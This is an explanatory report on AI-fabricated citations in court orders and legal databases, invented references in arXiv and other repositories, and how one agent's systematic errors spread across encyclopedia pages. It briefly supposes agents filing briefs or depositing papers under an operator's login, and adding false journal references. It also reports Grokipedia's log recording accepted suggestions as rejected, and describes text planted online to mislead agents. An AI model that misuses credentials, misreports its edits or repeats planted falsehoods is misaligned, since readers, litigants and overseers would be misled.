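Castel knew he was reproducing fake cases, but the trial judge in a Georgia divorce apparently did so unknowingly. Nimat Shahid had asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that a published notice was not a proper way to tell her about the proceedings. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited fictitious cases in reply. The judge refused the request in an order that contained two of those cases (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI*).

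In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a penalty on Lynch for a frivolous motion. The court made no finding about how the false citations got into the order, but noted that Lynch appeared to have prepared it. In many American state courts, the judge asks the winning side's lawyer to draft the order and then signs it, so an invented case can pass from a brief into an order without the judge looking it up.

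Orders from local trial courts like this one rarely reach the commercial databases, so the two citations probably spread no further than the court's own file. But they still harmed Shahid, who filed her request in October 2023 and had only just been granted a new hearing at the end of June 2025. The error came to light because she appealed, which many people who lose in a trial court never do.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of such decisions, lists similar cases from 2026. In *Payne v. State*, a criminal case, he records that both a prosecutor and a judge used false authorities. Georgia's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order in May and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

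### Orders drafted by judges' own staff

In the summer of 2025, two US district judges issued orders containing false material introduced in their own offices. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which put made-up quotations from cases into an order, Bloomberg Law reported. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said his law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. According to MeriTalk, Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case.

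Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. They replied two weeks later, and he published their letters. The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the replies as admissions that staff had used generative AI to draft the orders.

An opponent has every reason to find the mistakes in a brief. But a draft order normally stays within the judge's office, and the parties first see it when it is already binding, so the office's own review is the only check before publication.

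Both judges changed that review. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reports that Neals barred clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI and set up several levels of review. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft and a printout to verify each cited case. The printout should expose invented cases, since a case that doesn't exist can't be printed. It would not have caught most of the errors in his order, which concerned the parties and the evidence. Catching those errors requires comparing the draft with the case file.

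The federal courts had already sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance recommends checking all AI output independently, warns against delegating decisions to AI, and reminds judges that they are accountable for work done with AI's help. The guidance is advisory.

### What happened to the faulty text

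Neals and Wingate both withdrew their orders. Wingate explained that "it would be confusing to leave a flawed opinion on the record". His concern was reasonable, since a lawyer who finds two versions of an order may cite the wrong one. But removing the first version makes it harder for the public to see what was wrong with it, and does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Those copies can spread quickly because databases publish court decisions before an editor has read them. Lexis's copy of Watkins's opinion carries a notice that the text is the first available from the court and that the publisher has not yet reviewed it. The publisher adds its summary and its analysis of later cases afterwards. If a judge withdraws an order after a few weeks, subscribers may have had access to it for nearly all of that time.

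When a court lets a decision with false citations stand, the publishers keep its wording and add a warning. According to Westlaw's notice, the citations remain as part of the official record but links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new notice with a red exclamation mark. It also planned a feature that would take readers to the first suspect citation and show whether the case, the quotation or the holding was false. As of 5 June, the older Lexis warning appeared on 889 decisions and Westlaw's on 797.

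Westlaw's wording suits a case like *Mata* better than one like *Shahid*. Westlaw attributes the false citations to AI tools "used by a party or counsel" and says they "are not attributable to the Court". This is misleading when the judge relied on an invented case in the order, or when the order's false quotations came from the judge's own intern. A reader could wrongly conclude that the court had spotted the problem.

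According to UNC Law Library, the publishers of both databases have also made mistakes with these decisions, occasionally linking a fake case to a real one with the same citation. An invented case usually comes with a volume and page number, and an unrelated real decision may start on that page.

### How many cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026. A decision qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call.

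The total therefore counts decisions, not fake citations or punished lawyers, and some decisions deal with several fake citations. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. About 20 American entries involved neither group, including those where the user was a judge.

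Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025, and it has more than tripled since. But the quarterly numbers for 2026 have fallen, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

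The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Since the database had only 712 entries at the end of December, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026. If he keeps finding decisions late, the counts for recent quarters will rise too, probably most for the latest ones.

Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered, and he is surely right relative to the millions of documents that people file in court every year. But the database can only include fabricated citations that a court noticed and wrote about, so it gives little indication of how many went undetected. The Administrative Office told Grassley in 2025 that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally.

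Even if AI models invent fewer cases, their citations may still be unsound. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that a later court had set aside. Looking up the citation does not reveal this mistake, because the case exists. Hicks works for Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool matches citations against more than 18 million in its records. She acknowledges that the tool cannot tell whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

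### New rules for court filings

In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The wording covers false quotations from real cases as well as invented cases. American lawyers who sign a federal filing already vouch that their claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, so the Florida rule mostly makes an existing duty explicit.

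Other courts prefer to deal with individual offenders. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate about AI use in every case but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended two lawyers for six months in June 2026 and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has recommended requiring witnesses to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the essential content of their statements. *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță*, a Romanian report on an investigation that found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, describes the recommendation. American federal courts have proposed a separate rule for machine-generated evidence that no expert witness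 presents.

All these measures depend on a person who signs the document and can face a penalty. They would give a court grounds to punish an operator whose agent filed a false brief under a lawyer's login, but the court would first have to notice the false citations.

### Where a false edit would do the most harm

An agent with a publisher's credentials could alter the text of a judgment, but anyone who suspected a change could check it against the court's copy. Publishers also add their own material, mainly case summaries, links between cases, and marks that show whether a decision is still good law. This material is more exposed because there is no official version to check it against. So far, nobody has documented an agent tampering with it.

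Lawyers often read a summary to decide whether to open a case. If the summary leaves out the ruling they need, they may never see the judgment. A wrong link is easier to notice than an omission like this because it opens a case with a different name, but a missing link gives the reader nothing to notice.

Services called citators, such as Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, give each decision a short label showing how later courts have treated it. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) describes the labels used by JustisOne, a database with Irish cases. A later court's treatment is positive if the court followed or approved the decision, neutral if it only discussed it, and negative if it overruled, declined to follow or "distinguished" it. A court distinguishes a decision when it finds that the decision does not fit the facts at hand, which leaves it valid for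 other disputes. A lawyer who saw only "negative" could therefore wrongly conclude from a correct entry that the decision was no longer valid.

Suppose a trial court rules in an invented case, *Marsh v. Alder Homes*, that a landlord may end a lease by email if the lease allows it, and that a tenant who leaves early owes rent for the rest of the term. The appeal court upholds the ruling on email but rejects the one on rent, so the case should be marked "reversed in part". The publisher's agent, which updates the marks from new appeal decisions, records "reversed" instead, and a red warning appears beside the case.

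A year later, another landlord's lawyer needs authority for a notice sent by email. She finds *Marsh*, sees the warning and doesn't cite the case. The tenant's lawyer has no reason to mention a decision that helps the landlord. The judge's clerk checks both briefs and finds that every case is real and correctly cited. The landlord may lose on a point that an appeal court had already settled in landlords' favour.

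The opposite error would probably not last as long. If the agent had recorded "affirmed", a landlord's lawyer might cite *Marsh* to claim the remaining rent, and the tenant's lawyer would have a strong motive to read the appeal decision and point out that the appeal court had rejected that ruling. When a good case is wrongly marked as bad, lawyers don't cite it, so neither side has much reason to check the mark.

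One careful reader could still get the *Marsh* entry corrected by complaining to the publisher. The appeal decision would be in the same database, usually one click from the warning. It also helps that lawyers learn not to rely on a mark without reading the decision behind it. But the marks exist to save lawyers from reading every later case, and lawyers under pressure will use them that way.

Outsiders may eventually be able to test such marks more easily. Free Law Project is building a free, open-source citator and testing it against examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. A benchmark like that could reveal whether an agent regularly confuses "reversed in part" with "reversed", but only if the examples include enough partial reversals.

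### An experiment with Irish judgments

An agent can influence a judge without access to a legal database. Thompson and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia articles about past cases affect what judges cite and how they write. Ireland suited the experiment because only nine of its Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles at the start of 2019, and lower courts must follow that court's rulings.

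The researchers chose frequently cited Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2017 in seven areas of law, including family law, immigration and banking. They paired decisions from the same year and area that had similar citation records and press coverage. Law students, supervised by staff, wrote most of the articles about these decisions, and the same student wrote both articles in a pair. Of the 154 articles, the researchers published a randomly chosen half on Wikipedia between 2019 and early 2020 and withheld the other 77.

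They then compared how citations changed for the two groups. Because they had chosen at random which articles to publish, a difference larger than chance would explain had to come from publication, not from one group containing more important cases.

| Type of citation | Extra citations per case per month | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 0.064 | Yes |
| Citations by the High Court | 0.050 | Yes |
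| Positive citations | 0.023 | Yes |
| Neutral citations | 0.036 | Uncertain |
| Negative citations | Close to zero | No |

The overall increase was 39% of the average number of citations before the articles appeared. This was modest in absolute terms, with a typical case going from about two citations a year to about 2.7, or roughly 59 extra citations a year across the 77 cases. Nearly all of the effect came from the High Court, where cases start. The researchers found no measurable change in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suspect that High Court judges rely on Wikipedia more because they have heavier caseloads, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary workloads.

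They also compared the wording of judgments with the wording of the articles. Any two texts about the same case will share some vocabulary, so the researchers used the unpublished articles to measure how closely a judgment would resemble an article that its writer could not have seen. Judgments resembled the published articles more, even after the researchers removed direct quotations from the cases, so the students' own descriptions had apparently influenced the judgments.

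The experiment cannot show who read the articles. It may have been a judge, a judge's assistant, or a lawyer whose argument the judge then adopted. Thompson and colleagues argue that it was judges and their assistants. They reason that if lawyers on both sides had found the cases on Wikipedia, judges would have had to reject some of them, and negative citations would have risen too. The evidence for this is thin. Only 2% of all citations were negative, so even a doubling would have been hard to detect. The researchers say they can "conclusively" rule out equal effects on positive and negative citations, but the p-value for that test is 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

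*User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern, again only for the High Court. It describes the same experiment as the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. The results come from one small country and from cases that courts already cited often. Wikipedia may have less influence where lawyers have better summaries, as they do for American cases, or more where a decision is obscure.

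The articles were also as accurate as supervised students could make them. The experiment therefore shows that a Wikipedia edit can influence a judgment, but not that a false edit would go unnoticed. A judge who read the cited decision itself would probably notice a wrong summary. The shared wording suggests that some judges read only the article, although a judge could read the decision carefully and still borrow a sentence from Wikipedia. Another such experiment is unlikely to provide direct evidence, because researchers could hardly justify publishing false case summaries that might cause real litigants to lose.

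## Fabricated references and machine-written papers in research repositories

Unlike a legal brief, a preprint has no opponent looking for mistakes. Research repositories let authors share work without waiting for peer review, and they mostly leave references for authors and readers to check. They also receive far more papers than before. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit on authors.

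### What a repository checks

Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their subjects check an arXiv paper's topic and form, and whether it contains something original enough to interest specialists. Software compares the text with earlier papers and, according to CERN Courier (2026), looks for signs of unchecked chatbot output. Nobody repeats the experiments or routinely looks up the references. SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, also publishes without peer review.

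arXiv automatically assigns each paper an arXiv number and a DOI when it announces the paper, according to its help page *Availability of submissions*. Zenodo registers a DOI for every public upload. A DOI gives other researchers a stable address to cite, but readers may mistake it for a guarantee of quality. To keep citations stable, arXiv also treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and will delete it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

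Citation indexes such as Google Scholar then automatically collect the paper and its reference list, whether or not anyone has refereed it. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* cites a 2024 study that found more than 130 papers on Google Scholar that had been fabricated with GPT models.

### People, agents and existing records

In all the well-documented cases, a person deposited text that a language model wrote. arXiv allows authors to use language models if they report any significant use. It doesn't accept a model as an author, and everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Few authors seem to report their use. HKUST Library cites research in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of language model use, but only 1% of 200 such papers disclosed it. Some authors who didn't disclose it may have used a model only to polish their English, which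 they could reasonably consider too minor to report.

An agent could also deposit a paper by itself, but no confirmed case is publicly known. arXiv allows one account per user and, according to its *Identity and Affiliation* page, may permanently suspend anyone who misrepresents their identity. An agent that registered under an invented name would also need an endorsement. Using the login of an operator who has published before would be much easier. Such a deposit would look like any other, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

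No one has publicly documented an agent changing the metadata of existing records, such as the title, authors or journal. An agent with an author's login could change the records of papers that author had submitted. Changing an abstract on arXiv creates a new version that readers can compare with the old one. An added journal reference, which tells readers where a paper was later published, is easier to overlook because arXiv leaves it out of its mailings to subscribers. If an agent added a false one, an unrefereed paper would appear to have passed peer review.

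### How Zhao and colleagues counted invented references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 to measure how many were invented. The papers came from arXiv, SSRN, the biology repository bioRxiv, and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical journal archive. The team, which included arXiv founder Paul Ginsparg, also studied 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected.

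The researchers extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then excluded non-academic works, and the researchers cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles, accepting those that had a clear match or that it showed several papers had cited.

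A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, because databases miss some obscure works and software misreads some titles. The researchers therefore treated the share of references that went unmatched before language models were widely used as ordinary error, and counted only the rise above it as fabrication. If, to use invented numbers, 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabricated, but they could not tell which ones.

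| Source | Papers examined | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, began to rise in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. Social science and computer science had the highest rates. SSRN's rate is about five times arXiv's, but the researchers took SSRN's references from the DOI registry Crossref and arXiv's from the papers themselves, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The study's headline figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

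Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors use a model's list of mostly real papers without checking every entry.

### Whether language models caused the rise

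The timing alone doesn't prove that language models were responsible, since authors may also have started citing more works that databases miss. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts looked machine-written, and the references resemble those that models invent. They tend to list few authors, and the authors who exist have published 69% more than those named in comparable real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) separately tested ten models and also found that fabricated references list fewer authors than real ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models favour highly cited papers.

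A model invents references because it learns to produce likely text, such as a plausible title with a well-known name attached. *Hierarchical Memorization* adds that later training can make this worse by rewarding a confident answer over "I don't know". The paper also cites a 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, though both models are long out of date. In the ten-model test, none of 3,030 answers contained a formal reference unless the researchers had asked for one. An author who asks for ten sources to support a finished paragraph therefore risks getting fabricated ones.

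Zhao and colleagues suspect that the steep rise from mid-2024 came from assistants that search the web and add references automatically. The evidence for this is mixed. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each one with ordinary code. The test was small and did not cover general chatbots with web search, which may do worse.

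### Errors in the estimate

The method checks only titles, so it accepts a reference that combines a real title with the wrong authors or journal. It works less well for heavily mathematical papers and for fields whose references often leave out the title. It also misses citations of real papers that don't support the sentence citing them, a problem Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect than invented titles.

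The Google Scholar step probably lowers the estimate too. If several papers cite the same invented paper, the method may treat those citations as evidence that it exists, so the study is less likely to count an invented reference that has spread widely.

The figures are also more than a year old. Models have improved since August 2025, but arXiv now receives far more papers, so the number of invented references could have risen even if the rate has fallen.

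### What moderators and journals miss

arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate share of papers with invented references, probably because those papers have other faults as well. By August 2025 the estimated rate among rejected papers was 2.2%, several times the rate among accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass moderation. Moderators don't systematically check references, so this is hardly surprising.

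Peer review removes few of the remaining suspect references. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of those references were still in the published versions. Some may be real works that no database lists, which an editor would have no reason to delete. But even a generous allowance for those would leave many invented references in published articles.

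### Index entries for papers that don't exist

Google Scholar can create an entry for a work it has never found, using only the details in another paper's reference list. This is useful for old books and reports that aren't online. But an invented reference can also gain an entry, and an author who looks up the title may then conclude that the paper exists.

Zhao and colleagues looked for unmatched references to publications that do not exist but that already appeared in the reference lists of other papers. They found that the share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four sources. This is good evidence that invented references enter indexes and turn up in more than one paper.

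The same invented reference appearing in several papers is limited evidence that authors are copying from each other, because two authors who put the same question to similar models may receive it independently. *How LLMs Cite* found that 95.6% of references that at least three models agreed on were accurate, compared with 16.5% of references in general. Agreement between models is therefore a useful check, but about one in 23 of the agreed references still failed. Nobody has yet published a count that separates copying from repeated invention.

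### arXiv's rules since October 2025

arXiv has introduced four measures in a year, partly in response to machine-written papers.

| Date | Requirement | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review at a journal or conference. | arXiv will probably reject the paper. |
| 21 January 2026 | A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established author. An institutional email address is no longer enough. | The author cannot submit. |
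| 14 May 2026 (announced) | Authors must check whatever a language model wrote for them. | arXiv suspends the authors for a year and may then require peer review first. |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two new papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at once. | The author has to wait. |

Under arXiv's notice *Attention Authors* (2025), authors can post review articles only if they provide proof of acceptance, as The Decoder explains. The rule was a response to a flood of papers that arXiv called "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. The outlet overstated the rule when it said that arXiv would no longer accept such papers.

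Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the suspensions on X. They apply when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

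Dietterich wrote that suspended authors would afterwards need peer review before every submission. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier that arXiv would ask for this only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the condition after three peer-reviewed papers. CERN Courier describes the measure as enforcement of arXiv's existing broad policies on content and scholarly standards.

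According to The Insider, the October limit includes rejected papers because they also take up moderators' time. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Gault (2026) reports that computer science submissions have increased sixfold in two years. The Insider reports that increase only for the artificial intelligence section, which is more plausible. Computer science already supplied a large share of arXiv's papers, so a sixfold rise across the whole field would have far more than doubled the total.

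### How far arXiv can enforce the ban

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. arXiv receives roughly 24,000 submissions a month on average, according to Physics Today. If 3.6% of those contain a few invented references, as Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest, section chairs would have to confirm the evidence for each of about 860 papers a month.

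The study's method can't supply that evidence, because it estimates the rate of fabricated references without identifying which ones are fabricated. To suspend someone, arXiv must be sure that a cited paper doesn't exist, which takes longer than running a search that finds nothing. A leftover chatbot instruction is much easier to confirm, so the ban will probably catch the most careless authors and miss many who paste in one or two invented references.

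A suspension can also affect people who never used a model. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so a student could lose access over a supervisor's references. Sigurðsson said that submitters had sometimes listed a research collaboration as an author without telling its members, despite having no connection to it. arXiv doesn't hold people responsible if they were listed without their agreement, and would generally refer the submitter to their institution.

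### A place for disclosed machine-written research

Some researchers think machine-written papers should have their own venues. In October 2025 the Agents4Science conference at Stanford University required submissions to list AI tools as authors and used AI tools as reviewers. The organisers hoped the conference would help them develop guidelines for using such tools openly.

The argument for such a venue is quite strong. On arXiv, authors who disclose that a model did most of the work may expect closer scrutiny, so they have a reason not to disclose it. Where every paper is openly machine-written, nobody gains by hiding it, and researchers can study the mistakes without first guessing which papers a model wrote. Excluding machine-written papers altogether would also lose some correct results. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish report from October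 2026, mentions one that correctly solved a long-standing mathematical problem.

But mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is right. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that AI is sometimes very poor at explaining things to people. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that publishing results in bulk without context could harm the whole field. A new site called Hexagon is meant to address this concern by collecting machine-written "pre-preprints", which mathematicians still need to verify and understand.

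A separate venue for machine-written papers does more to solve the problem of disclosure than to ease the shortage of reviewers. Someone still has to read the papers, and if the reviewers are also models, they may miss the same errors as the models that wrote them. The venue also cannot stop people from submitting machine-written papers to arXiv without disclosing how they were written.

### The cost to honest authors

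The endorsement rule most affects people outside universities. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but an independent researcher may not know any established author in the field. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author in mathematics can qualify automatically only with both an institutional email address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher who has published papers may therefore still not qualify automatically.

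In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking arXiv for an accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of the dispute and doesn't show how common such cases are. The researcher published it on Zenodo, which requires no endorsement. Stricter screening at arXiv may send more papers to Zenodo, from both honest newcomers and careless chatbot users.

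Zhao and colleagues' results give some support for checking newcomers more closely. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. This doesn't mean that most newcomers invent references. Endorsement doesn't test whether they do, because arXiv doesn't expect endorsers to read the paper in detail.

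Established researchers can also have their papers rejected. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, the cognitive scientist Hahn (2026) objects to arXiv's rejection of one of her papers for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". She argues that such judgements are poor indicators of quality, which is why reformers wanted authors to publish first and then let the field judge the work. Her argument is persuasive when the field has time to read what people publish, but it is harder to apply when submissions double in two years.

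Weak screening also harms honest authors. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks. The monthly limit addresses this more directly than the endorsement rule because it depends on how much someone submits, and few honest authors finish more than two papers a month. However, it favours large teams because it applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects big collaborations to take turns uploading, which a researcher working alone cannot do.

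## How one agent's error spreads across many pages

Someone who misreads a column in a census table usually gets one town's population wrong, but an agent that misreads the same column while updating the articles on every town in a country can get all of the populations wrong in the same way. This is a systematic error, meaning that one cause produces the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.

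Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent spreading an error across an encyclopaedia's articles on a large scale. TomWikiAssist wrote only a few articles before it was blocked, and OpenAI's agents mostly wrote messages to each other. The closest known case is probably Grokipedia, whose edit log showed many accepted suggestions as rejected after Grok apparently rewrote much of the site. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older bots, machine translation, and tests of how often language models make the same mistakes.

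### Where repeated errors come from

Many systematic errors start with a source format that leaves something out. A British database may give a date as 03/04/1931, meaning 3 April. If an agent reads the database's dates the American way, with the month first, unless that gives an impossible month, it will get 132 of the 365 dates in a year wrong. The others come out right because the day is above 12 or is the same number as the month. Every wrong date is still a valid date, so nothing looks odd on any single page.

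A label can also leave out important information. *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), a post on Wikimedia's community blog Diff, describes a workshop with speakers of Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan. Seediq's four dialect communities share one language label. The organisers asked Grok to translate a paragraph from Chinese, using Seediq Wikipedia as a reference. Community members found the result generally understandable, but it mixed features of different dialects. The organisers could not tell whether their vague request had caused this. If the shared label was the cause, other translations made this way would probably have the same fault.

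Another cause is something false that a model learned in training. Every copy of the model has the same error, so agents run by ten unconnected operators can all make the same mistake. On a wiki, their edits would look like agreement among ten independent editors.

An agent's choice of sources can also be biased, for example towards pages that are free to read, in English or near the top of a search. Hundreds of articles may then lean the same way even if each sentence matches its source, much as Korean articles made with WikiVault reproduced English Wikipedia's editorial choices. This bias is harder to correct than a wrong date because an editor may find no false sentence to remove.

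Sometimes the agent does what its operator asked, but the instruction is wrong. An operator might tell an agent to update every town's population from the new census without realising that the census counts whole municipalities, including the surrounding villages. If a legal publisher told its agent to mark each appealed case as "affirmed" or "reversed", the agent would mislabel every case reversed in part.

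Finally, an agent may rely on text that someone planted for it to find. If it treats a false web page as an ordinary source, it can repeat the falsehood in every article where the subject comes up. People fall for false pages too, but each person usually edits only a few articles. Unlike with an accidental fault, the person who planted the text can choose the error.

### How correlation changes the number of errors

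If an agent makes n edits, each with probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong edits is np, whether or not the errors share a cause. A shared cause changes how far the actual number is likely to be from np.

To see why, count each edit as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one edit, a measure of its spread, is p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between the errors in any two edits, each pair has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders:

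Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

For 10,000 edits with an error rate of 2%, the expected number of errors is 200 and the variance, np(1 − p), is 196. The standard deviation is its square root, 14, which is roughly how far the number of errors tends to be from 200.

| Correlation r | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Number of independent edits that would tell as much about the error rate |
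|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 200 | about 443 | about 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 | 1 |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 edits, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong edits will almost always be between about 160 and 240. If they are perfectly correlated (r = 1), there is a 98% chance that no edits are wrong and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are.

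A correlation of only 0.1 between errors makes the standard deviation of the number of wrong edits more than 30 times as large as it would be if errors were independent. Several patterns of error could produce this correlation. In one, there is a 17% chance that a fault makes about 1,180 edits wrong, and otherwise every edit is right.

The last column of the table, which is n divided by the expression in square brackets, matters to anyone who judges an agent by its record. At r = 0.1, an operator can learn about as much about the agent's long-run error rate from 10,000 past edits as from ten independent ones. The 10,000 edits may all have been right because the agent had not yet come across the date format that it misreads.

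These correlations are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured r for an agent's edits. It would also differ between pairs of pages. Two articles based on the same census table might have nearly perfectly correlated errors, while their errors would have almost no correlation with those in an article on a painter. The formula still works if r is the average correlation over all pairs, provided each edit has the same error rate.

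### When agreement between pages stops being evidence

A reader who doubts a date often looks it up on a second page. Suppose three articles all give 1931 as the year a lighthouse got its new lamp. If three people had worked independently, each with a 2% chance of error, the chance that all three were wrong would be eight in a million, and the chance that they also chose the same wrong year would be smaller still. If one agent with the same chance of error took the year from one source and put it in all three articles, the chance that all three were wrong would be 2%, so checking the second and third articles would give the reader no further evidence that the year was right.

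When several pages make the same claim, the reader usually can't tell whether one agent added it to all of them or different editors added it independently, because a language model can phrase the claim differently each time and the edits may come from accounts with different names.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong,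 since good models would tend to be marked wrong together on those questions.

Different models sometimes choose the same wrong answer even when many wrong answers are available. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did so on six more. The models are now old, and these seven cases came from a set of more than 12,000 questions.

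Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

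Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong, because the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models even though the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. But someone who already had the best model would have lost accuracy by consulting the other 14.

Agreement between models is still useful for some questions. In the test of ten models described earlier, references that several models agreed on were usually accurate. A model can invent a reference in many ways, so two models will rarely invent the same one by chance. They are much more likely to give the same wrong date, place name or answer to a four-option question, because there are fewer possible wrong answers.

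### Correcting a shared cause in bulk

However, correlated errors are easier to repair, because mistakes with a shared cause can be corrected in bulk once someone has found that cause. If an agent makes 200 mistakes because it misread one column of a table, an editor who works this out can list the pages that used the table and correct them with a script in an afternoon, whereas 200 unrelated mistakes by different people would have to be found one by one.

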